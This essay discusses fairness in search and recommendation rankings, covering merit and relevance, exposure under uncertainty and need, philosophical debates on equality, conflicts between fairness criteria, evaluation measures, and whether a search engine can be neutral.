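Search engineers developed relevance scores to put useful results first, and researchers later reused them as a measure of what providers deserve. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, suspect that researchers did this largely for convenience. They propose five conditions that a score should meet before it stands in for worthiness, and test scores inferred from clicks against those conditions.

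| Condition | What it requires | Result on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Worthier items get higher scores | Met |
| Consistency | Scores settle down as the data grow | Met |
| Stability | Repeated runs give similar scores | Met |
| Comparability | Ratios between scores match ratios of worth | Failed for single items, met for groups |
| Availability | Every item has an unbiased score | Failed |

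Two of the three datasets were artificial, and the third contained Wikipedia articles for a single query. Each had 50,000 items with known relevance labels. The researchers simulated users who looked more often at higher positions, trained a ranking system on the resulting clicks with a standard correction for position bias, and compared the system's scores with the labels.

Comparability matters most for proportional exposure. Sorting pages only requires knowing which of two is better, but sharing out exposure also requires knowing by how much. The rank correlation between inferred and true relevance, which would be 1 if the two orders matched perfectly, was 0.09 and 0.23 on the artificial datasets and 0.27 on the Wikipedia articles, all below the researchers' own threshold of 0.3. The errors mostly cancelled out at the level of groups. On the Wikipedia data, for example, the ratio between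 the two groups' average relevance was 1.04 by the labels and 1.02 by the inferred scores.

The failure on availability is less worrying than it sounds. The system scored every item, but the scores had a different distribution from the labels. The researchers point out that this is expected when the labels come in a few grades and the scores can take any value. Replacing true relevance with inferred relevance also had little practical effect on fairness measurements, changing the score for fairness between groups by 0.4% to 1.4%.

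All five tests compare the inferred scores with the relevance labels, and the researchers had to assume that the labels were proportional to worthiness. A score could therefore pass every test and still reward the wrong thing. Balagopalan and colleagues recognize this and ask whose benefit should count, because an employer gains from seeing applicants who will stay for years, while an applicant gains from being seen by employers who are likely to hire. They also mention another idea of merit, that applicants deserve attention for their qualities rather than for the benefit anyone gets from seeing them. Someone who has chosen among these ideas can use the five conditions to check the measurement.

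### Ranking when merit is uncertain

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, keep merit but drop proportional shares. They point out that a ranking system has no direct measure of merit, only evidence such as star ratings or exam marks. If one product averages 3.9 stars from ten reviews and another 3.8, the first is probably better, but it might well not be. They think it would be highly unfair to put the first product on top every time.

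They ask the system to work out a probability distribution for the merit of every item and to rank accordingly. If the evidence gives page A a 60% chance of being better than page B, then A should come first in 60% of searches and B in 40%. For longer lists, the definition is

chance that an item is ranked in the top k ≥ φ × chance that it truly belongs in the top k

for every item and every k. The number φ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strict the rule is. At φ = 1, the system has to match the probabilities exactly. At φ = 0.5, page B must come first in at least 20% of searches, so the system can favour A in up to 80%. A simple way to satisfy the strict version is to draw a possible merit for each item from its distribution, sort the items by those draws, and draw again for the next search.

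The researchers tried this with films, using average ratings from the MovieLens database as merit. They inferred the distributions from a tenth of the ratings and ranked 40 films at a time. The strict version lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under the most extreme settings. They say the industry would consider 2% substantial but not catastrophic. The loss was small partly because the system could not distinguish many of the films, so sorting them by expected rating was not much better than ordering them at random.

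This rule can lead to a very different verdict from proportional exposure. In the original six-page example, there is no uncertainty about the relevance scores, so even the small difference between 0.77 and 0.76 is certain. Sorting by relevance is then perfectly fair by the 2021 definition, and the small publishers stay at 22.5%. Under proportional exposure, the same list gives them about ten percentage points too little. Joachims and Ashudeep Singh helped to write both definitions, which base exposure on merit but differ over whether someone who is slightly better should get slightly more exposure or simply come first.

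Singh and colleagues accept the objection that their method only moves the value judgement to the choice of probability distribution, and say that the judgement belongs there. Any ranking favours some people over others, so the question for them is whether outsiders can find and examine the reasons. In their example, an admissions officer believes that rich applicants have better exam marks because they can afford tutors. The officer could take some points off the rich applicants' marks. Singh and colleagues would rather have the officer write down how likely each level of merit is, given an applicant's marks and wealth, so that others can check and dispute the assumptions.

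This is a good reply to anyone who accuses them of hiding the judgement, but it explains less well where merit comes from. Statistics can show how much tutoring raises marks, and so how much ability a given mark indicates. But to write down a distribution of merit, the officer must already have decided that universities should reward ability. Someone who thinks universities should reward achievement would use the marks without adjusting them.

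Singh and colleagues' own example about research grants illustrates the same point. One scientist is certain to produce work worth 1 unit of merit. Another has a 1% chance of producing work worth far more, and will otherwise produce nothing. Under the strict rule, a funder may choose the second scientist only 1% of the time, however great the possible discovery. Singh and colleagues reply that a funder who wants great discoveries should define merit as the chance of making one, which would give the second scientist the stronger claim on the same evidence.

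The strict rule can also lead to poor recommendations. In another of their examples, a job site recommends one person for each opening. Its operators know that an applicant from the majority group has a merit of 1, that one applicant from an underrepresented group is very slightly better, and that the others in that group have no merit, but they cannot tell the members of that group apart. If the group has ten members, the strict rule requires the site to recommend each of them 10% of the time and never to recommend the majority applicant, who is certainly not the best. Employers would get a suitable person once in ten attempts on average. Singh and colleagues see an advantage here, because the operators would have a strong reason to learn more about a group they have neglected. Until they do, employers and the majority applicant lose out because of this ignorance, whereas under ordinary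 sorting the best applicant does. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine who ought to bear the harm.

### Exposure according to need

Some researchers now want to replace merit with need. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that equal exposure can be worth very different amounts to different providers. An established brand may care mostly about sales, while a new one may be eager just to be seen. They estimate what a provider gains from a ranking as

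Gain = sum over its items of (chance of being seen) × (value of a view + relevance × value of a sale)

Relevance here is the chance that someone who sees the item buys it. Each provider has a target, and a ranking is fair if every provider's gain is the same fraction of its target.

Suppose that two brands sell one product each and that one viewer in ten buys. The new brand values a view at 10 and a sale at 20, so it gains 12 from each view on average. The established brand values a view at 1 and a sale at 50, so it gains 6. If both have the same target, the established brand needs twice as many views to reach it. The new brand therefore gets fewer views even though it values each one more, unless the platform gives it a higher target. Sellers would have a reason to understate how much they gain from each view, so a platform that used the formula would need a way to check their claims.

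The researchers built a ranking method called EquityRank that weighs fairness in this sense against relevance to users. They tested it on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and video games, Google reviews of businesses in Alaska, and beer reviews. No platform had given them data on what providers want, so they drew the values and targets at random. Their best version came closer to equal fulfilment of targets than any other method on three of the four datasets. On the beer reviews, a simple rule that always serves the provider furthest behind its target did better. EquityRank also matched the mix of views and sales to each provider's preferences better, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.85, while no other method exceeded 0.32. These results show that a platform could serve stated needs if it knew them. Because the needs were random numbers, the results are not evidence of what real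 sellers need or whether sellers would report it honestly.

Biega and colleagues and Tu and colleagues both call their aim "equity", but they define it differently. For Biega and colleagues, equity means attention in proportion to relevance, which Tu and colleagues regard as a form of equality because it ignores differences in need. Tu and colleagues' newer formula reproduces this proportional rule if every view is worth 1, every sale is worth nothing and each provider's target is its average relevance. The moral judgment therefore lies mostly in the choice of targets, which Tu and colleagues leave to negotiation between the platform and its providers. In a footnote, they suggest that the targets could protect disadvantaged providers from very low revenue or promise more to merchants who pay higher promotional fees.

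## Which equality, and between whom

All the rules for sharing exposure require some kind of equality, whether in attention, in attention relative to relevance, or in progress towards each provider's target. Even a search engine that sorts by relevance treats pages equally in one sense, because it applies the same rule to each. A critic who complains of unequal treatment therefore has to say what should be equal, and among whom. Long before web search existed, philosophers and lawyers were debating whether such questions can be answered from the idea of equality alone.

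### Westen's charge that equality is empty

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the law professor Peter Westen argued that the ancient principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out Westen's reasoning. If "alike" means alike in every respect, the principle applies to nobody, because no two people are. If being alike in some respect is enough, the principle requires the same treatment for everybody, because any two people have something in common. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in the respects that matter morally, and to know which those are, we need a rule for how to treat people with certain features. Once we have that rule, we can give everyone it covers the treatment it prescribes, and adding that they are equals changes nothing.

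If the search engine in the earlier example rounds its relevance scores to one decimal place, all six pages score 0.8, and treating equals equally means giving them the same exposure. At two decimal places, no two pages are equal, and the principle does not apply. Waldron (1991), in *The Substance of Equality*, a review of Westen's later book on the subject, compares two objects that weigh 15.71 and 16.01 ounces. A fine balance shows a difference, while a grocer's scale shows a pound for both, and which scale to use depends on why someone is weighing them. Computer scientists who demand individual fairness, the similar treatment of similar items, make the same kind of choice when they decide how close two scores must be to count as similar.

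Waldron also shows that an argument can sound egalitarian but rest on a principle that isn't about equality. Suppose someone objects to giving graduates double votes because people are equally rational and should therefore have equal votes. This objection relies on the principle that the weight of a vote should depend on rationality, which supports equal votes only if people are equally rational. Similarly, the principle that exposure should depend on relevance supports equal exposure only if the ranked items are equally relevant.

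### What Westen's critics think equality adds

Westen's critics mostly grant that equality needs help from some other standard. Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, calls this obvious and says it proves only that equality is insufficient, not that it is meaningless. He thinks equality is also necessary, because we cannot learn from any other concept that treating people differently matters. On his view, the owner of the page ranked sixth can ask why the page ranked first gets nearly three times as much exposure without first having a theory of merit, because the difference itself requires a reason. Westen could answer that it requires one only if the search engine already owes publishers something. A shopper who walks past one shop to reach another also treats the two differently, but owes neither an explanation.

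Burton replies that legal rules are just as empty as equality. The American constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but a court cannot decide from those words alone whether hanging the governor in effigy is speech. It has to judge whether the act is more like criticising the governor in public or hanging a real person. If Westen's argument defeats equality, it defeats rules too, so Burton concludes that the argument proves too much. A rule to rank by relevance has the same gap, since it does not specify whether a good page in the searcher's second language counts as relevant. Burton's reply is a strong defence of equality as a way of reasoning, but it does not support a purely descriptive definition of fair ranking, because it makes rules depend on the same judgements of likeness.

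In 1997 the law professor Peters agreed with Westen that the traditional principle of equality is a tautology, but he identified another principle that is not: the fact that one person has received a certain treatment is itself a reason that bears on how others should be treated. Suppose a search engine demotes a price-comparison site for copied text but spares its own comparison pages, which copy just as much. Under a rule against copied text, only the favour to the search engine's own pages is wrong. Under Peters's second principle, the rival site would also have some claim to the same leniency.

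Waldron argues that equality can help to choose between rules. His main example comes from the Iraqi missile attacks on Israel. The Israeli government issued gas masks to citizens but not to people in the Occupied Territories, and said it did not have enough for everyone. Giving everyone the same number of masks would have meant giving out none, so the government needed a rule of priority. It could put citizens first, or rescue workers, or the people in most danger.

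Waldron tests these rules by asking whether a government that followed each one would show equal concern for the interests of everyone it rules. Giving masks to rescue workers helps even the people who go without, because someone will be there to treat them. Giving masks to those in most danger evens out the risk. In his illustration, people with a sealed room have a 10% chance of harm in an attack and people without one have a 50% chance, which a mask would reduce to about 10%. The government's policy of putting citizens first offers non-citizens nothing, so equal concern rules it out. Waldron admits that equal concern does not decide between the other two rules.

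A search engine that put large publishers first just to please them would fail the same test. Sorting by relevance could pass, since all readers gain from good results, and so could proportional exposure, since it also considers what publishers lose. Equality therefore narrows the choice of rules, but it does so as a moral premise about whose interests count, so it is itself an external criterion.

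Some complaints about ranking do not depend on equality. Waldron describes a country where the police break up black citizens' demonstrations and leave white citizens' alone. Banning everyone's demonstrations would be equal, but it would not satisfy the black demonstrators, who want to be able to demonstrate. Adam Raff's complaint that Google gave Foundem no way to appeal is of this type, because refusing everyone an appeal would not have helped Foundem. Voting is different, because the value of a vote depends on the weight of everyone else's, and exposure is like voting in this respect. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) stress in *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey of the technical research, that a ranking places items relative to one another, so the result for one always depends on the results for the rest.

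### Equality of what

Three years before Westen's article, the economist Amartya Sen asked what egalitarians should want to equalise. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) argues that the usual answers coincide only if people are much the same. He imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility, meaning happiness or satisfied desires, from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" who enjoys everything. Suppose the two share 100 units of money, and utility grows with the square root of income, so each extra unit adds a little less utility than the one before.

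| What the two have equally | Disabled person's income | Pleasure-wizard's income |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from one more unit of money | 20 | 80 |
| Money | 50 | 50 |
| Total utility | 80 | 20 |

The first row is the utilitarian answer. Total utility is greatest when both people would gain the same from one more unit of money, because moving money between them would then no longer raise the total. The pleasure-wizard turns money into utility more efficiently and so gets most of it. The second row follows from John Rawls's theory, which compares people by their "primary goods", such as income, rights and opportunities, and gives the disabled person neither more nor less because of the disability. Each division is equal in one respect and unequal in the others, a point that the philosopher Bernard Williams called fundamental in his London Review of Books review of a later book by Sen.

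Sen rejects all three as complete accounts of equality. Under the third, a disabled person who happened to be cheerful would lose the extra help. He proposes that people should be equal in their basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, eat properly and take part in the life of the community. If a wheelchair costs 30 of the 100 units and the two people split the rest evenly, the disabled person gets 65, cheerful or not. Sen concedes that applying his proposal requires weighing capabilities against one another, and that the weights will depend on the society.

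Exposure plays the same role for providers as income does for the people in Sen's example. An auditor who wants to equalise exposure can count it. To equalise what providers would gain from one more view, the auditor needs an experiment or a model to estimate what would have happened if they had been seen more often. Sen draws the same contrast between total utility, which an observer can in principle record, and the utility of an additional unit of income, which depends on a situation that has not occurred.

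Sen also describes how a theorist can appear to avoid the choice by scaling utility so that one unit has the same social importance whoever receives it. Maximising the total is then right by definition, and he remarks that few people will object because "it says so little". Ranking by merit would likewise be fair by definition, and just as uninformative, if merit were defined as whatever ought to earn exposure.

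### Equal pages or equal classes

People who have agreed to equalise exposure still have to decide between whom. In the six-page example, equal exposure for each page gives the two small publishers' pages 33.3% of the total. Equal exposure for each class of publisher, large and small, would give them 50%. If one company owned all four of the large publishers' pages, and the two small pages had different owners, equal exposure for each of the three owners would give the small publishers two thirds.

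The search engine can deliver the first of these shares by shuffling the pages, but it can't deliver the other two. Even if it puts both small publishers' pages at the top in every search, they get only 49.4% of the exposure, and the total benefit to users falls by 1.2%.

Giving the two classes equal shares of exposure would harm users only slightly, but it would substantially affect individual pages. Each small publisher's page would average 25% of the exposure and each large publisher's page 12.5%. The page with a relevance of 0.76 would get twice as much exposure as the page with 0.77. This satisfies a form of group fairness, which requires some quantity to be equal across groups, but violates individual fairness under almost any reasonable definition of which pages are similar.

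Someone who cares about the people who wrote the pages will probably count pages, while someone who worries that a few companies dominate the news has a reason to count classes or owners. The large publishers can object that the result depends on how the auditor draws the classes. If the auditor splits the large publishers into newspapers and broadcasters, there are three classes, and equal shares again give the small publishers a third. The ranking has not changed, so the auditor would have to explain why those classes matter.

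### The conflict over risk scores

A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that American criminal courts used to predict reoffending, drew wide attention to a conflict between two kinds of equality. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups.

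Two mathematical papers soon explained how both sides could be right. One was *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and the other was Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Chouldechova's version uses a relation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ unless the predictions are perfect. The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

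| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A court could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% by flagging 160 of its harmless members instead of 40. A flag would then be right half the time in that group, compared with 80% in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Such scores can be equally accurate for both groups, and also treat reoffenders alike across groups and non-reoffenders alike across groups, only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

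The same arithmetic applies to rankings with a cutoff. Suppose a job site ranks 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups, and employers look only at the top 700. The table describes the result if "suitable" replaces "reoffends" and "seen" replaces "flagged". In each group, employers see 80% of the suitable applicants, and 80% of the applicants they see are suitable. But they see 20% of the unsuitable applicants in one group and 5% in the other.

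But the moral significance of the numbers changes. A false positive in the jail case can keep a harmless person locked up, whereas on the job site it means that employers see an unsuitable applicant. Few people would think the second group's unsuitable applicants have much to complain about. People might care more about the 140 suitable applicants whom employers never see because 140 unsuitable ones took their places. A ranking also cannot move one applicant up without moving another down, whereas a judge can release one defendant without jailing another.

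Other parts of the result are harder to apply to ranking. It counts errors against a definite outcome, but a page that 77% of searchers find relevant has no single correct status. A search engine can also distribute exposure in small amounts by varying the order of pages, whereas a flag is either applied or not. The rules for exposure also conflict in a simpler way. Two groups can have both equal average exposure and equal exposure per unit of relevance only if their average relevance is also equal, as it very nearly is in the six-page example.

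### Whether to trust the scores

Which equality to insist on depends partly on what people believe about the data. Zehlike and colleagues give an example with eight university applicants. Each has a total score made up of school grades and two admission tests. Each also has predictions of how well they would do in scientific subjects and in the humanities. The university will interview four of them, in order.

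| Applicant | Sex | Race | Total score | Predicted in science | Predicted in humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Man | White | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| C | Man | Asian | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| D | Woman | White | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| E | Man | White | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| F | Woman | Asian | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| K | Woman | Black | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| L | Man | Black | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| O | Woman | White | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Applicants E and O are equal in science, although E's total score is more than twice O's. B has the highest total score but ties for last in the humanities. The admissions officer has to decide what the university is looking for before anyone can say which applicants are alike.

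If the officer goes by the total score, the university interviews B, C, D and E, whose scores add up to 47. Half the applicants are women, so an officer who wants the same proportion among the interviewees replaces E with F, which lowers the total by two points. Applicants interviewed early may have an advantage, so the officer may also want the balance to hold from the top of the list down, which moves D ahead of C. None of these lists includes a black applicant. To match the proportions of each race, the university would interview B, C, D and K, for a total of 44. It can't match the proportions of every combination of sex and race with four places, because F and K would have to get half a place each.

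*On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, describes two beliefs about data that can lie behind such choices. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that scores accurately record the quality that matters. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in that quality, so any gap in their scores comes from how society or the test has treated them. The men in the table average 10.5 and the women 7.5. An officer who holds the first belief uses the scores as they are, while one who holds the second could add three points to each woman's score. B and D would then tie for first, followed by C and F.

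Research on recommendations is divided in the same way. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) observe that someone building a career recommender may think the data exaggerate the differences between men's and women's preferences, since many occupations have become more balanced, and so want both groups to get similar recommendations. Where the differences seem genuine and stable, Vassøy and colleagues think it may be better to trust the data and make the system work equally well for each group.

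These worldviews are partly beliefs about facts, so evidence can count against them. A university could check whether women do better in their degrees than men with the same total score, which would suggest that the score underrates women. The check is imperfect if the university treats its women students badly, because their results will also reflect that treatment. Even a real gap in preparation would not settle whom the university should admit, because an admissions officer who is sure that the scores are accurate may still think that it should make allowances for applicants who went to poor schools.

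People who disagree about this usually hold different conceptions of equal opportunity. On the formal conception, the university should judge everyone by the same relevant qualifications, however they acquired them, which favours B, C, D and E. Rawls also wanted people with the same talent and ambition to have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The table cannot show whether they do, because it doesn't separate talent from the effects of schooling.

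Another conception, which the economist John Roemer developed, holds that people should not lose out because of circumstances beyond their control. One way to apply it is to compare applicants only with others in the same circumstances. If sex is the only circumstance, B and D come first in their groups, and C and F second, so the university interviews those four. If race is the only circumstance, K replaces F. If the officer uses sex and race together, six of the eight applicants come first in their group, and the method no longer determines which four to interview. Adding circumstances makes the comparison fairer by its own standard but less useful, and the scores do not show where to stop.

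Zehlike and colleagues want researchers to state which objective each method serves, because an officer would otherwise struggle to tell which methods are comparable. They accept that variety among the top results can be a purely technical requirement, but write that "fairness is never purely technical". They also think fairness applies mainly where the data describe people. That would weaken the case for equality between pages themselves, but not between the people who publish them.

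### Measures that disagree

An auditor who has chosen a kind of equality still needs a measure that tracks it. In the doctoral thesis *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) complains that researchers often propose and use measures without finding out how they behave. They may not know which lists would get the best and worst scores, or whether some lists would make the measure divide by zero. The proportional exposure rule divides by zero when every page in a group has a relevance of zero.

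Rampisela also identifies "non-realisability", a flaw where a measure cannot reach the ends of its own scale. Suppose a search engine always shows the six pages in the same order, and an auditor applies the Gini coefficient to their exposure. The coefficient is 0.20 for all 720 possible orders, because each order divides attention into the same six amounts. This is also the highest value possible for these pages under the logarithmic model, since varying the order only evens exposure out. A reader who knows that the scale runs from zero to nearly one might take 0.20 as a sign of near equality, when it is the most unequal result possible. The auditor can fix this by dividing the coefficient by 0.20. Rampisela offers corrections for several such flaws and classes others as unresolvable.

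Vassøy and colleagues examine a measure that may not show whether different groups of users get similar recommendations. A recommender system typically summarises each user's tastes in a list of numbers, called a representation. Some designers try to remove all traces of gender or age from it. To check their success, they train a classifier to guess a user's group from the representation and record its AUC, a score that is 0.5 if the classifier does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the groups perfectly. Designers have tended to assume that a low score means the groups get similar recommendations.

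The researchers tested this on ratings from about 6,000 users of MovieLens, a film site, and on artificial datasets. They also tried to guess users' groups from the 40 items that each system recommended. Removing demographic traces made the recommendations more alike between groups. But on the film data, the recommendations revealed almost nothing about gender or age while the representations still scored around 0.6. Removing more information at that point could make the recommendations worse without making them more equal. Systems with the same representation score could also differ considerably in how much their recommendations varied between groups, so the score is a poor guide to which system treats the groups more similarly.

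A score of 0.5 can also mean that the test failed, because a classifier that has memorised its training examples may do no better than chance on new users even when the information is there. Vassøy and colleagues think this explains some of the perfect scores in earlier research, and that others come from testing systems on users from their training data. Their own best system, tested only on new users, scored about 0.6.

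They also compared measures of the recommendations themselves, using two very simple systems, one that recommends items at random and one that recommends the most popular items. Both follow the same procedure for everyone and leave out items the user already knows.

| Measure of equality between groups | Random items | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier cannot guess the group from the list | Very good | Poor |
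| Each item reaches the groups in proportion to their size | Good | Very good |
| The groups' most frequently recommended items match | Worst possible | Very good |

The random system scores badly on the last measure because it spreads its recommendations over thousands of items. The 40 that come up most often in each group are a matter of luck, and the two sets have nothing in common. The same spread lowers its score on the second measure. If a group makes up 30% of users and the system recommends an item only once, the group's share of that item's recommendations is either zero or 100%. The system that recommends popular items fails on the first measure because it skips what people have already seen. If men have watched most of the popular war films, it recommends those films more often to women, and a classifier can detect the pattern. Someone who thinks equality means the same procedure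 for everyone would call both systems fair regardless of these scores. Someone who wants men and women to see the same films would object to the second system because its procedure, applied exactly, recommends different films to each group.

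## Neutrality as faithfulness to an aim

People who judge a ranking by its procedure rather than its results often ask for neutrality instead of equality. A neutral search engine could leave small publishers at the bottom of every list, as long as nothing improper influenced the order. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that his company delivers its results "in a neutral way". Phillips-Brown examines what that claim would have to mean and concludes that no search engine can meet the standard it sets.

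### A definition borrowed from science

His model is a long debate about whether science can be free of values. Philosophers distinguish epistemic values, such as fitting the evidence, which lead scientists towards the truth, from values such as profit or peace, which do not. On the usual definition, science is neutral only if non-epistemic values play no role in its core practices, such as gathering evidence. A scientist breaks this rule if she ignores signs that smoking causes cancer because a tobacco company pays her. She also breaks it if she discards evidence that a virus came from a laboratory because she fears publishing it would start a war, even though her motive is good. She does not break it by studying pesticides in order to feed more people, since most philosophers think choosing a question is not a core practice.

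Phillips-Brown explains the rule by saying that science aims at truth, and that other values can pull it away from that aim. He extends the idea to anything with an aim. A tour guide whose job is to show visitors the local sights does not do it neutrally if he takes them to shops that pay him a commission. Search engines aim at relevance, so a search engine is neutral only if no other value plays a role in how it orders pages.

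"Aim" here means the task that makes something a search engine, which may differ from what its owners want. Companies run all the major search engines for profit, but making a profit is not part of the task of searching. Phillips-Brown takes this distinction from the philosopher Jessie Munton. He also mentions that many photocopiers will not copy banknotes. Their aim is still copying, so their failure to copy banknotes is not neutral, although few people would want them to behave differently. The definition is purely descriptive, because neutrality depends on whether a foreign value affected the result, not on whether it should have.

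### Why relevance leaves the order open

The argument that search engines cannot be neutral is also modeled on one in the philosophy of science. A scientist may be 95% sure that a drug is safe, but she can't determine from her evidence alone whether 95% is enough to accept that it is. She also has to consider how bad a mistake would be, so her decision depends partly on a value other than truth. Phillips-Brown borrows only the form of this argument and takes no position on whether it succeeds. One reply is that the scientist can report the 95% and let others decide what to do. It is harder for a search engine to leave the decision to others, because it has to put some page first.

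Phillips-Brown argues that relevance is a multidimensional concept, which Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, define as one that depends on several underlying respects. How democratic a country is, for example, depends on its elections, its turnout, the independence of its judges and other factors. Phillips-Brown's example is a search for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes Hurricane Hortense, which few people remember. Another is brief but covers Hurricane Katrina, which people still discuss. The first page gives more information, while the second covers a more prominent subject. He thinks that no weighting of these dimensions is the correct one, so the pages are incomparable, meaning that neither is more relevant overall and they are not equally relevant either.

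We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose the first page scores 0.9 for how well it covers the topic and 0.4 for popularity, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the search engine gives topic a weight of w and popularity the rest, the first page leads when

0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w)

This simplifies to 0.4w > 0.5(1 − w), so the first page ranks higher only if topic has a weight above 5/9, or about 0.56. Someone has to choose a weight above or below that figure, and relevance alone does not determine the choice.

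Equal weights have no definite meaning until someone has chosen the scales, so they are not an obvious neutral choice. With the original scores, they put the second page ahead, by 0.70 to 0.65. But an engineer could just as reasonably measure popularity by the square root of the original score, so that a few very famous subjects don't swamp everything else. The popularity scores then become 0.63 and 0.95, and equal weights put the first page ahead, by 0.77 to 0.72.

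### Purposes and lotteries

An obvious objection is that the searcher's purpose determines the weights. A priest once asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered that he did it because the money was there. Sutton had explained why a thief would choose banks over grocery shops, but the priest wanted to know why a man would become a thief. Two people who type the same question into a search engine may differ in the same way, and different pages are relevant to each.

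Phillips-Brown accepts all this and agrees that some purposes settle the weights completely, but he argues that others do not. A child who has just heard of hurricanes and wants to explore the subject has no particular fact in mind, so her purpose doesn't settle whether Katrina matters more than how storms form. A search engine could let her choose, as shops let customers sort by price or rating, but she would still see some default order first and would have no good reason to change it.

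Engineers have a different reply. The standard probabilistic reading already turns relevance into a single number, the share of searchers who find a page relevant. If 60% of the people who search for "hurricane" find the first page relevant and 55% find the second relevant, the first page ranks higher and nobody has to weigh topic against popularity. This removes the gap by replacing the ordinary idea of relevance with a vote. The designer still has to decide whether a schoolchild's vote counts as much as a meteorologist's, and whether to ask people straight after the click or a week later, when they know whether the page helped. A search engine can apply such a definition neutrally, but adopting the definition is a value judgement.

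Drawing the weights at random might seem to favour nobody, but it still requires choosing how to run the lottery. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. It could draw among the six people, or first draw a party and then one of that party's candidates.

| Draw | Each Democrat's chance | Each Republican's chance | Chance that a Democrat is chosen |
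|---|---|---|---|
| By person | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
| By party | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |

The draw by person is neutral only between the candidates, and the draw by party is neutral only between the parties. The newspaper can't be neutral in both ways at once.

Choosing the weight at random raises the same difficulty. If the designer draws w from all values between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the first hurricane page leads 44% of the time. If she draws from three settings (topic only, equal weights, popularity only), it leads a third of the time. If she tosses a coin between the two pages, it leads half the time. All three methods are random, so she needs another reason to prefer one.

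The argument shows that something other than relevance has to settle the order, but it does not quite show that another value does. A programmer might type 0.5 out of habit, which is hardly a value. A lottery that she picked on a whim would also keep out money, politics and everything else that people usually fear. But she cannot defend her setting by appeal to relevance. If the owner of the second page asks why topic should not count for less, she has to give some other kind of reason or admit that she has none.

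### Whether pages are really incomparable

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue in *The case for comparability* that the logic of words like "more" and "as" rules out incomparability. If two things can have a quality to some degree, then either one has more of it or they have it equally. If they are right, either one of the hurricane pages is more relevant than the other or the two are equally relevant, even if nobody can tell which.

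A common argument against comparability is that if the two pages were exactly equal in relevance, adding one useful sentence to the first should make it more relevant than the second. Yet people who couldn't choose between the pages before usually still can't, which suggests that the pages were never equal. Believers in comparability can answer that "relevant" is vague, or that people are bad at detecting small differences.

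Some of the arguments for comparability start from the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the good one is better. Applied to relevance, the principle implies that a relevant page is always more relevant than an irrelevant one. This conflicts with some apparent cases of incomparability. Suppose that the original and improved versions of the first page are both incomparable with the second page, and that only the improved version is good enough to count as relevant. If the second page is not relevant, the improved version is more relevant than it. If the second page is relevant, it is more relevant than the original version. Either way, one of the pairs is comparable, which contradicts the supposition. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers the arguments that use this principle and maintains that things can be incomparable in value.

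If Dorr and colleagues are right, neutral search is possible in principle. There would be a true order of relevance, perhaps with some ties, and a designer who sincerely tried to find it would be neutral even if she got it wrong. But she could not find out by experiment whether the true weight of topic was 0.5 or 0.6. An operator that claimed to be neutral could always say its weights were its best estimate, and nobody could refute that.

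Because Phillips-Brown defines neutrality as the complete absence of values other than relevance, his argument does not require incomparability to be common. Perfect neutrality is impossible if relevance fails to settle the order of results for even one search. But if such searches were rare, search engines could come so close to neutrality that the impossibility would hardly matter.

A rough calculation suggests that pairs of pages whose order depends on the weighting aren't rare. When one page scores higher than another on every dimension, it ranks higher under any weighting. If the scores on each dimension were unrelated, this would happen in half of all pairs with two dimensions, one in eight with four, and about one in 500 with ten. But real scores are related, and a page about mushrooms scores lower than both hurricane pages on every dimension. Most comparisons across the whole web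 are therefore probably easy. The hard ones are mostly among the good pages near the top of the list, where each page has some strength that the others lack and where readers look.

### Values that override and values that complete

Phillips-Brown distinguishes two roles that outside values can play in ranking. They override relevance when they put a less relevant page above a more relevant one, and they complete it when they only settle an order that relevance leaves open. This distinction is a reply to the worry that, if outside values always play some role, every search engine is biased in that sense and complaining about bias may seem pointless.

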